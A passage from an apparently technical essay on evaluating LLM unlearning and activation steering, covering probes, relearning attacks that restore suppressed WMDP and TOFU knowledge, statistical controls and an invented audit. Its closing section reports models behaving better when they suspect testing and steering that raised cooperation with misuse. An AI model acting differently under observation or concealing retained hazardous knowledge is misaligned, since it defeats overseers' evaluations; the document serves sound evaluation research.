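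It is harder to avoid mistaking suppressed knowledge for removed knowledge, because a probe finds only what a linear classifier can decode at the layer it examines. On Qwen3, the probe got 10% of the forgotten cities right after RMU and 11% to 17% after NPO, compared with 10% in the absent model. It found nothing at layer 21 after RMU because Kaleem had set RMU to scramble the activations at that layer. RMU could change only the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 20, so all the earlier layers were still identical to those of the model that held the facts.

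The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. In the hiding models, it showed the answer as clearly as in the present model up to the last frozen layer, after which the answer disappeared. After RMU, a partial trace of the answer remained in the middle layers. After NPO on Qwen3, the answer's probability in the middle layers was lower than in the absent model, so NPO had lowered it well before the output.

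Kaleem also checked a rule based on how far activations move. It counts forgetting as specific to the target if unlearning moves the activations for forgotten people at least 1.5 times as far as those for people no model was taught about. The rule failed on known cases, so the distance an activation moves is a poor guide to what information it has lost. On GPT-2, the rule rejected LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept, because the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40. It also accepted a Qwen3 hiding model with a ratio of 1.60.

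### Why relearning can contradict a probe

A relearning test trains the model briefly and checks how fast the forgotten knowledge returns. Kaleem trains on facts about half of the forgotten people and measures accuracy on the other half. One person's birth city carries no information about another's, so the training can't supply the answers directly. Kaleem also trains the same model on people no model was taught about, which controls for any gain from general repair or practice with the question format.

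The two tests gave opposite results for the same NPO models. Kaleem scores both tests on a scale where 0 matches the absent model and 1 matches the present model. On Qwen3, the NPO models scored between 0.01 and 0.11 on the layer 21 probe, which looks like removal, but between 0.70 and 0.84 on relearning, which looks like suppression. RMU scored 0.00 on the probe and 3.2 on relearning. The relearning score can exceed 1 because the present and absent models gain similar amounts on that test, which makes the scale unstable.

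The contradiction is less certain for NPO than these positions suggest. With 48 people per model, chance can move an AUROC by about 0.12. For NPO on Qwen3, the AUROCs for relearning (0.58 to 0.61) and for the probe (0.54 to 0.62) are all within about 0.12 of 0.5, so chance could explain them. Kaleem also ran relearning on only one absent model. The evidence is much stronger for RMU, where the AUROC is 0.82 for relearning and 0.50 to 0.54 for the probe.

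A toy model shows how both tests can be right. Suppose that the activations carry a signal for each person i:

signal_i = g × s_i

Here s_i stands for the stored city, and g is a setting that all the people share. Unlearning could turn g down almost to zero and leave every s_i in place. A probe would then find nothing, because the signal would be too weak to detect among the other activations. Brief training on half of the people would turn g back up, so the other half's cities would return too. In a model that never learned the cities, every s_i is zero, so changing g has no effect.

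Real networks are less tidy, but Kaleem suggests a similar explanation. The weights may still be close to those of the present model even when the activations no longer carry a readable signal. In that case, the probe measures what the activations carry now, while relearning measures how much training it takes to restore the answer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the speed of relearning to the fact that it mainly restores the dominant components of the activations, where the changes made by unlearning are easy to reverse.

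### When the test teaches

The main objection to relearning tests is that they may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to a well-known result on the model Zephyr that most researchers would call recovery. After RMU, Zephyr answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After training on five examples from outside the forget set, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original 64.4%.

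A relearning test that uses multiple-choice questions can indicate recovered knowledge in a model that never learned the facts. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were created and so couldn't have known about them. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions share patterns that carry over from one author to another. The correct options may tend to be more specific than the wrong ones, for example.

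Their objection also covers tests that leave the weights alone and search for a prompt that brings the knowledge out. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Choosing the right answer from four options takes 2 bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right takes about 1,430 bits. The prefix is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. To show that prompts can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the biology test itself and used that copy to find a prefix. Putting this prefix before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

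The bit count is only an upper limit. A search that uses fewer than ten questions has no direct access to the answers to the other 1,290. But Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that information can reach the prefix through the model used in the search. In the attack they criticise, the search also compares the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, so information could come from the original model too.

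The third part of the objection concerns the form of the answer. When Feng and colleagues gave an unlearned model a prefix found for it, its accuracy was 53.9% if they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters and 26.3% if the model had to write the answer. After relearning, models often returned to their original accuracy when scored by letters, but not when scored by the probability of the answer's text, especially after NPO. Recovery also took fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. Feng and colleagues conclude that a test should add as little information as possible and cover the ways people will actually use the model.

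The objection makes some results uncertain, but it can't explain all of them. Five examples from outside the forget set can't contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions. They could teach the model to answer in the right form, but then the knowledge must have been there already. Shortcuts in the benchmark are harder to rule out.

The control that answers the objection is to give a never-taught model exactly the same training:

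evidence of residual knowledge = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the never-taught model

Suppose the unlearned model's accuracy rises from 10% to 40% and the never-taught model's from 10% to 30%. Then teaching could account for 20 points of the unlearned model's 30-point gain, and the other 10 are evidence of knowledge that remained. Kaleem makes this comparison, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it for models unlearned on TOFU. The comparison works well with invented facts, but for WMDP, a never-taught model would need pretraining on data without the hazardous material, so relearning results there usually lack this control.

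### How much relearning restores

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare what unlearning does to a model's weights with what relearning brings back. Their main measure, CoFi, starts from how sensitive the loss is to each weight θ_i on a collection of texts:

F_i = mean of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

They compute this for every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices before and after unlearning. The shift is the size of the change relative to the original values:

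shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

They measure the shift on the forget set, on neighbouring material that the model should keep, and on general text from Wikipedia. Each unlearned model goes into the first of these classes that fits:

1. No-op: the shift is below 1.5% on all three.
2. Globally destructive: the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters as large as the larger of the other two.
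3. Partially localized: the shift is larger on the forget set than on neighbouring material.
4. Collateral dominant: the shift on neighbouring material is at least as large as on the forget set.

Ataee and Triantafillou then briefly trained the unlearned models on a small sample of the forget set. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 69.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly before unlearning. ATU, Adaptive RMU and direct preference optimization (DPO) are three other unlearning methods.

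| Method | Class | Shift: forget set / neighbouring / general | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | no-op | 0.03% / 0.03% / 0.2% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
| RMU | partially localized | 7.1% / 6.0% / 0.2% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | collateral dominant | 6.4% / 6.6% / 0.5% | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| NPO | collateral dominant | 6.1% / 12.2% / 1.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
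| DPO | collateral dominant | 7.6% / 17.8% / 0.2% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | globally destructive | 4.2% / 6.9% / 15.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Among the models that had not collapsed, those that seemed to have forgotten the most before relearning regained the most accuracy, because they all returned to about the same level, close to the original. The gain was therefore roughly equal to the apparent forgetting. The rank correlation of 0.65 between the shift on the forget set and the accuracy regained is thus weak evidence that the shift measures how durable the forgetting is, since a method that barely lowers accuracy leaves little to regain.

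After training on a small sample of forget-set texts, a Zephyr model unlearned with RMU rose from 26% to 54% accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. It had scored 55% before unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou had no control model that had never learned the material, so the training could have taught the answers rather than restored them. But a small sample is unlikely to contain the answers to thousands of questions, and new teaching would not normally stop so close to the original score.

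Relearning also restored abilities that RMU was not meant to remove. After RMU, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 60% on neighbouring biology questions and from 75% to 50% on neighbouring computer security questions. Relearning returned both to exactly their original values. The question sets are small, but at least some of this hidden damage also seems to have been suppression rather than removal.

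NPO raised Llama's perplexity on the forget-set texts by a factor of about 10³¹, yet the model still answered 53% of the biology questions before any relearning.

After gradient ascent, the model seemed to resist relearning perfectly only because it had collapsed. Its accuracy on general questions had fallen from 65.7% to 26.8%, about the rate for guessing, and rose only to 28.7% after relearning. The model's large shift on general text helps distinguish this collapse from successful removal.

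Zephyr was an exception among the collapsed models. After gradient ascent, it too was guessing on both hazardous and general questions, but relearning raised its accuracy on the hazardous ones by 0.17. Relearning may well have repaired the model's general ability to answer questions rather than restored the knowledge that unlearning targeted, but we can't tell which from the gain alone.

The class depends on the model and the data as well as the method. RMU was classed as a no-op on Qwen3 32B, partially localized on two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr. On TOFU, most methods were no-ops, which could mean that unlearning failed or that removing a few recently learned facts takes only a small change. CoFi and behavioural tests also gave different results on selectivity. With DPO, the shift on neighbouring material was more than twice that on the forget set, yet accuracy on neighbouring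 questions fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore use the classes to decide which models need more testing, and don't treat a large shift as proof that knowledge is gone.

### Measuring access to the answer

Every relearning test needs another training run, so a measurement that predicted its result would be useful. Song and colleagues propose one called J-Access. They ask about a forgotten author without giving the name and check whether it appears among the top ten words that the middle and later layers point to. They count only questions where the model's written answer doesn't contain the name.

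To turn activations into words, they use the Jacobian lens. The logit lens treats middle-layer activations as if they were final ones, which can fail when unlearning has changed how the model represents information. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that estimates, from ordinary text, how the later layers would transform it. If A is the share of questions on which the name appears, the score is

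J-Access = (A_unlearned − A_never-taught) / (A_original − A_never-taught)

For example, shares of 45%, 10% and 60% give a score of 35/50, or 0.7. A score of 0 matches the never-taught model, and 1 matches the original.

They applied this to 398 publicly released models that eight unlearning methods had produced from TOFU. In 85% of them, the name appeared more often than in the never-taught model, and the median score was 0.69. By method, the median was 0.00 for NPO and 0.88 for RMU. It was 1.00 for a method that trains the model to say it doesn't know, so this refusal training had apparently left access to the names unchanged.

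J-Access also predicted recovery, though only for whole models. Song and colleagues trained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others, then subtracted the recovery that the same training produced in the never-taught model. The rank correlation between the score and this excess was 0.35, rising to 0.71 when the score included words from the facts as well as names. Models with higher scores also recovered in fewer steps. But among models that had passed a basic test of forgetting, where a warning would be most useful, the correlation was only 0.18.

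The score did not predict which facts would return. Its AUROC for separating facts that recovered from those that didn't was 0.504, about chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share, like g in the toy model. If so, training on a few authors would reopen the route for all the authors.

Training models to lower their J-Access score clearly didn't improve deletion. With the strongest penalty, J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that recovered rose from 28% to 39%, and a separate measure of how deeply the knowledge was deleted hardly changed. The training had made the knowledge harder for this test to detect. The experiment used only three runs per setting, so the size of the increase in recovery is uncertain. By contrast, some RMU models that scored well on the separate measure had a J-Access of 0.05 and no recovery.

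### The shape of the activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge without specifying the answer. They take a question about a concept, replace the identifying name, and subtract one activation from the other:

Δv = h(question) − h(anonymised question)

Most of the grammar cancels out. The differences should point in similar directions across many questions if the model knows the concept, and scatter if it doesn't. For directions of length one, the average squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their average cosine similarity, so it is 0 when they all point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles to each other.

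In all ten models that Peleg and colleagues tested, the directions were much more scattered for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter, with a squared distance 1.2 higher on average. Some of that gap may come from the range of topics rather than missing knowledge. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, whose directions could differ even in a model that knew them all. A better test would measure the directions for the same TOFU questions before and after teaching a model the answers.

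After unlearning, the relation between scatter and recovery depended on the recovery method. Placing examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scattered directions (rank correlation −0.51). With activation steering, more scatter, by a related measure, went with more recovery (correlation +0.48). The negative correlation reflects very small differences, because examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from any of the models.

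Scatter therefore isn't a general safety score, but it can show when an intervention has changed little inside a model. After gradient ascent on Llama 3 8B, the model's answers about the concept it was meant to forget had no word overlap with the correct ones, yet the directions were almost as closely aligned as in the original model.

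## How to design an evaluation that catches both errors

An evaluator who says that a model has forgotten certain facts and is otherwise unchanged is making two claims, and each needs its own tests. The evaluator should write down both claims and the acceptable loss before testing, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to fit the results. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) sets such limits for steering. A vector counts as useful only if, on average, it raises the target score by at least 1/12 over the unsteered model and by at least 1/24 over matched random vectors. It may lower factual fidelity and coherence by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a decrease in at most a tenth of the answers, and may raise refusals by at most two percentage points. A vector that ruined one answer in twenty and left the rest intact could still pass.

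The claims also determine which reference models are needed. Comparing the modified model with the unchanged one can reveal hidden damage, and comparing it with a model never trained on the forget set can reveal residual knowledge. A developer who can't train that second reference model should claim less, for example that the modified model answers at chance under the prompts tested. For steering, the natural references are the unsteered model, the same model with the behaviour requested in the prompt, and the model steered with random vectors.

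### Sweep the strength, then freeze it

Results at a single strength can mislead, because a different strength might work equally well with less damage, or work where the tested one failed. In unlearning, strength depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave each of eight unlearning methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU, and SimNPO ranked first overall. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) ran SimNPO on TOFU with OpenUnlearning's default settings. Llama 3.2 1B still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average probability of about 0.85, and SimNPO ranked near the bottom. The two studies combine different measures, but tuning probably explains much of the difference in ranking.

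The evaluator measures both the intended effect and the damage at each strength, then picks a setting by a rule fixed in advance, such as Raj's limit on capability loss. The final test needs new questions because the best setting in a sweep scores well partly by chance. Suppose ten settings each truly lower accuracy by 3 points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point. The best-looking setting will, on average, seem to lower accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

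If the frozen setting fails on the new questions, the evaluator reports the failure. Kaleem chose a learning rate on one training run, used it for the others, and excluded any run that missed the criteria rather than retuning the rate. The report should include the excluded runs too, because a method that works in two runs out of three is less reliable than it looks from the two successes alone.

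### Give fluency, relevance and correctness their own scores

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues had Claude Opus grade answers about knowledge the model should have kept. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and gives separate grades from 0 to 2 for accuracy and quality. An accuracy grade of 2 means the answer clearly states the expected information. A quality grade of 0 means gibberish or loops, and 2 means fluent text. A separate prompt grades how much the model reveals about the forget set.

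Accuracy and quality grades can fall by different amounts. On a test of forgetting Harry Potter books, the full BLADE method scored 1.40 for accuracy and 1.69 for quality. A version that changed all the model's weights, instead of training a small set of added ones, scored 0.70 and 1.25, so accuracy halved while quality fell by about a quarter. This version also had a perfect score for not revealing the books, so someone who looked only at leakage and prose quality could have preferred it. The comparison uses one run of each version, but the gap in accuracy is large.

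A third grade could cover relevance, as in AxBench. Asking for each grade in a separate prompt is also safer, because a judge that has just rated an answer as fluent may score its accuracy higher than it otherwise would.

Automatic judges need checking against human raters. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a judge with three human raters and required a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. (Macro-F1 is the average across categories of a score that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The judge scored 0.562 overall and zero in one of the main categories, so Luo and colleagues based their conclusions on the human ratings. A judge can also refuse to grade some material, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with copyrighted material in the BLADE study. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used Opus 4.6 there instead, which makes those grades less comparable with the rest.

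Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, no judge is necessary.

### Choose tasks that could expose the damage

The most useful tests for hidden damage cover knowledge close to the target and tasks where the model has to write a checkable solution. For steering, a close test can be the same situation with one detail reversed. Luo and colleagues steered two models away from sycophancy and tested them on 64 facts, with one prompt per fact where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. They scored the answers in two ways, which gave four results. In all four, the steered model did better when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have counted them all as successes. But in three of the four, it did worse when the user was right, so steering may simply have made the model contradict people.

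Results also differed between choosing a fixed answer and writing one. When Luo and colleagues compared the scores of complete answer choices, Qwen3 14B improved with mistaken users without getting worse with correct ones, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not. When the models wrote freely and people rated the text, DeepSeek passed, giving mistaken users the correct fact 17 points more often, while Qwen failed with a gain of under 2 points.

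Every written test should also report how many answers never ended and how many the software could not parse. Accuracy over all answers shows what a user would get, while accuracy among the finished ones helps show whether the model lost the skill or only the ability to stop. The token limit has to be high enough for answers to end on their own. Luo and colleagues capped answers at 64 tokens, and nearly all of Qwen's answers and about 98% of DeepSeek's reached the cap, so their test couldn't show which answers would have ended. The test also needs enough answers, because even if none of 100 fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

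### How many questions are enough

With n questions and accuracy p, the standard error of the accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 64 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/64), or about 6 points, so the 95% interval extends about 12 points in each direction.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the answers that change matter. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and δ the fall in accuracy. To detect that fall with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it is real) at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

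n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

Suppose 15% of answers change, with 9% going from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right. The fall is 3 points, and

n = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.0009)/0.0009 ≈ 1,300

If the two models answered different questions and both scored near 50%, the evaluator would need about 4,400 for each model.

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, just enough to detect a 3-point fall under these assumptions. With 64 problems, the smallest fall an evaluator could detect as reliably is about 13 points. Detecting a 1-point fall would take nearly 12,000 questions. Raj used between 1,172 and 1,500 questions per benchmark in the final capability test, which suits a limit of 3 points much better than one of 1 point.

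An evaluation shows that a model kept an ability only if the whole confidence interval for the change stays within the acceptable loss, as in Raj's rule. Finding no significant fall isn't enough. If the true change is zero and 15% of answers flip, about 1,300 questions again give an 80% chance of ruling out a 3-point loss.

### Testing the measures of forgetting

Measures of forgetting can be wrong, so Dorna and colleagues tested twelve of them on models whose training they knew. They trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's forget set in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. Their first test was how often a measure gave a higher score to a model with the facts than to one without them.

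The second test covers changes that should not affect the verdict. Compressing a model to 4-bit weights teaches it nothing, so a measure loses marks if the supposedly forgotten knowledge seems to return afterwards. Dorna and colleagues also trained unlearned and never-taught models on the forget set. Here a measure gets

R = gain of the never-taught model / gain of the unlearned model

with a maximum of 1. If the never-taught model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.5, which suggests that the measure had declared the knowledge gone too early. For these checks, they used only models that had kept at least 80% of their utility and that the measure in question had counted as unlearned.

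| Measure | Detects known facts | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength depends on how much of the original answer the evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. Membership inference uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the model was trained on it. Word overlap ranked the two kinds of model in the wrong order in about a fifth of comparisons. No measure did best on every test, so there is good reason to use several.

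The ranking may not carry over to other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeats the comparison on LLaVA 1.5 7B, which handles images and text, and finds that BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranks first. A high score for detecting known facts also has limited meaning, because none of the 30 models that learned the facts had been trained to hide them. Kaleem's hiding models are a harder test, and their answers looked almost the same as those of a model never taught the facts.

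### Comparing a steering vector with random ones

Any large enough push on the activations changes a model's behaviour somewhat. To find out how much of an effect belongs to the chosen direction, Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector with random vectors that disturb the model equally. They measured disturbance on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the target behaviour:

κ = mean over neutral prompts of Σ p log(p/q)

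Here p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the steered model's. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero if steering changes nothing. They adjusted the length of every vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. Comparing vectors of equal length wouldn't be fair, because later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

One experiment on Qwen3 14B used three families of 320 random vectors. Vectors in the first family could point in any direction. Those in the second stayed within the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. The steering vector is an average of differences between paired examples, and the third family was made by randomly flipping the signs of those differences before averaging them. The steering vector itself raised the anti-sycophancy score by 4.23.

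| Random family | 95% of vectors had an effect below | Vectors that beat the steering vector | Share with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Randomly reversed differences | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

Vectors in random directions had an average effect of 1.12, so the disturbance alone produced about a quarter of the steering effect. The third family, made by reversing some of the paired differences at random, came close to the steering vector's effect because its vectors often still resembled the steering vector. If all the paired differences were identical, this method could only produce the original direction or its opposite. The four vectors that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities to it of 0.80 to 0.93. The comparison with this family narrowly missed the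 1% significance level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance (p = 0.016), but it did not test the steering vector against unrelated directions.

Even a direction with a similarity of about 0.3 to the steering vector gave 73% of its effect. So the steering vector works clearly better than unrelated directions, but many rough approximations of it work nearly as well. The averages also hid failures on at least 7 of the 128 test questions, where steering moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

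One random vector is not enough for this kind of control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction shifted the target behaviour by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Failing a strict test also means little unless something can pass it. Luo and colleagues checked their test with a vector for switching from English to French, which passed in both models they tried.

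SteerCheck measures the intended effect, but the same design would also work for measuring hidden damage. An evaluator could run GSM8K with the steering vector and with random vectors of equal κ to see whether a drop in accuracy comes from disturbance in general or from the steering vector's direction.

### Keeping the setting under deployment conditions

Users' requests are worded differently from test prompts, and nobody retunes a steering vector for each user. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose one steering strength on separate data and keep it for three checks, or gates. The first tests whether steering reliably produces the behaviour on ordinary prompts, and the second tests whether accuracy holds up on four general benchmarks. The third repeats the behaviour test with changes such as an added role, a different template, another language or a question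 encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

For refusal, they report results on all three gates for two steering methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the first gate, and only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed the other two.

That one pass under changed conditions is partly due to the scoring. The third gate divides the behaviour score under the worst change by the ordinary score. On Gemma, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, so the method kept 83% and passed. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, so the method kept 66% and failed. Both ended near 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options, and Gemma had the better ratio only because it started lower. Comparing steered and unsteered models under the same change would be fairer, especially because a model that can't decode Base64 will guess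 with or without steering.

All three gates use multiple-choice tasks, so a developer whose users read long answers would need to add written tasks. In addition, the rule for choosing the strength is based only on the behaviour, and a weaker setting might have done better on the second gate.

### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has taught a model facts about some fictional people, made it unlearn 400 of those facts, and trained a reference model without them. The developer fixed all settings before the tests.

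| Test | Original | Unlearned | Never taught | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 0 to 2 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 1.91 | Reads well; abilities unknown |
| MMLU, 1,500 questions | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.1% | No sign of broad damage |
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 74.0% | 66.0% | 73.5% | Hidden damage to written mathematics |
| GSM8K answers that never end | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% | Failure to stop explains part of it at most |
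| Other fictional people, 800 questions | 85.0% | 71.0% | 84.5% | Hidden damage near the target as well |
| Forget set, four options, 400 questions | 91.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% | Suppressed, perhaps removed |
| Held-out forget set after relearning, 200 questions | not run | 58.0% | 34.0% | Residual knowledge |

If 15% of MMLU answers changed, the 95% interval for the change in score is −2.6 to +1.4 points, which rules out a 3-point loss across MMLU as a whole. If 20% of GSM8K answers changed, the interval is −10.4 to −5.6 points. Unfinished answers rose by 3 points, so at least 5 of the 8 points lost on GSM8K must have another cause.

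The never-taught model scores about as well as the original on everything except the forget set. Never learning these facts therefore doesn't harm mathematical ability or knowledge of the other people, so the damage to both must come from the unlearning method.

The last two rows change the conclusion about forgetting. An accuracy of 26% could mean that the facts were removed or only suppressed. The developer then trains the unlearned model and the never-taught model on half of the forgotten facts and tests them on the other half, where they had started at 26% and 25%. The unlearned model gains 32 points and the never-taught model gains 9, so teaching can't explain 23 points of the unlearned model's gain. Even if all four scores vary independently, the interval for that excess runs from about 10 to 36 points.

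If the never-taught model had also gained 30 points, the 58% would not have been evidence of residual knowledge. If both models had gained only 9 points, the result would have been consistent with removal, though another method of eliciting the facts might still succeed. Training the models on people none of them had learned about, as Kaleem did, would show how much of the gain comes from general repair.

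The current model meets neither claim. The developer can try other settings, but the next final test needs new questions, because the results on these questions will have influenced the choice of settings.

### Cost and access to the weights

Sweeps and relearning take a lot of compute because each setting needs its own training run. In the BLADE study, one run of negative preference optimization took about 6 minutes on a 1-billion-parameter model with TOFU and about two hours on a 7-billion-parameter model with news articles. At those speeds, 27 tuning trials would take under 3 hours on the small model and about 54 on the larger one. The whole study used about 450 GPU-hours, not counting failed attempts and parameter sweeps.

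Random controls for steering need no training, but each random vector requires another full set of answers. Luo and colleagues ran some prompts under 963 conditions, made up of 960 random vectors, the steering vector, its reverse and no steering. Running all of GSM8K this way would take about 1.3 million solutions, whereas 20 random vectors would take about 26,000. It is sensible to run the tests that need little compute at every strength first, then run relearning and random controls only on the few settings that pass.

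Auditors who can only send prompts to a model can still run all the written tests, count unfinished answers, and ask for forgotten facts in many wordings. If the service also returns token probabilities, they can check whether a forgotten answer is less likely than it is in a model that was never taught the fact. Relearning, probes and steering controls require the weights or the developer's help. These auditors may therefore be able to prove that knowledge remains, but they have much less basis for saying it is gone.

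### Steering in system cards

Developers also steer models during safety audits, where the same controls matter for a different reason. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so Anthropic weakens the internal representations linked to that suspicion and checks whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 with staged temptations and multi-turn audits, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, describes the effect on a range of alignment-related behavioural tests. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, steering Claude Mythos Preview this way made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

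These results describe behaviour, and it is unclear whether the 2026 cards also report how steering affected general capability. Without a capability check, if the model cooperates more with misuse, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or steering may have made it worse at recognising a harmful request.

Some researchers have added controls of this kind. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method and also tried numerous control vectors, which can show whether other directions have similar effects. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steers open models toward and away from test awareness while monitoring their performance on other tasks. The capability chapter of a system card can't replace that monitoring, because a score for the released model doesn't measure a steered copy. Anthropic's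 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, evaluates the final models unless it specifies otherwise.
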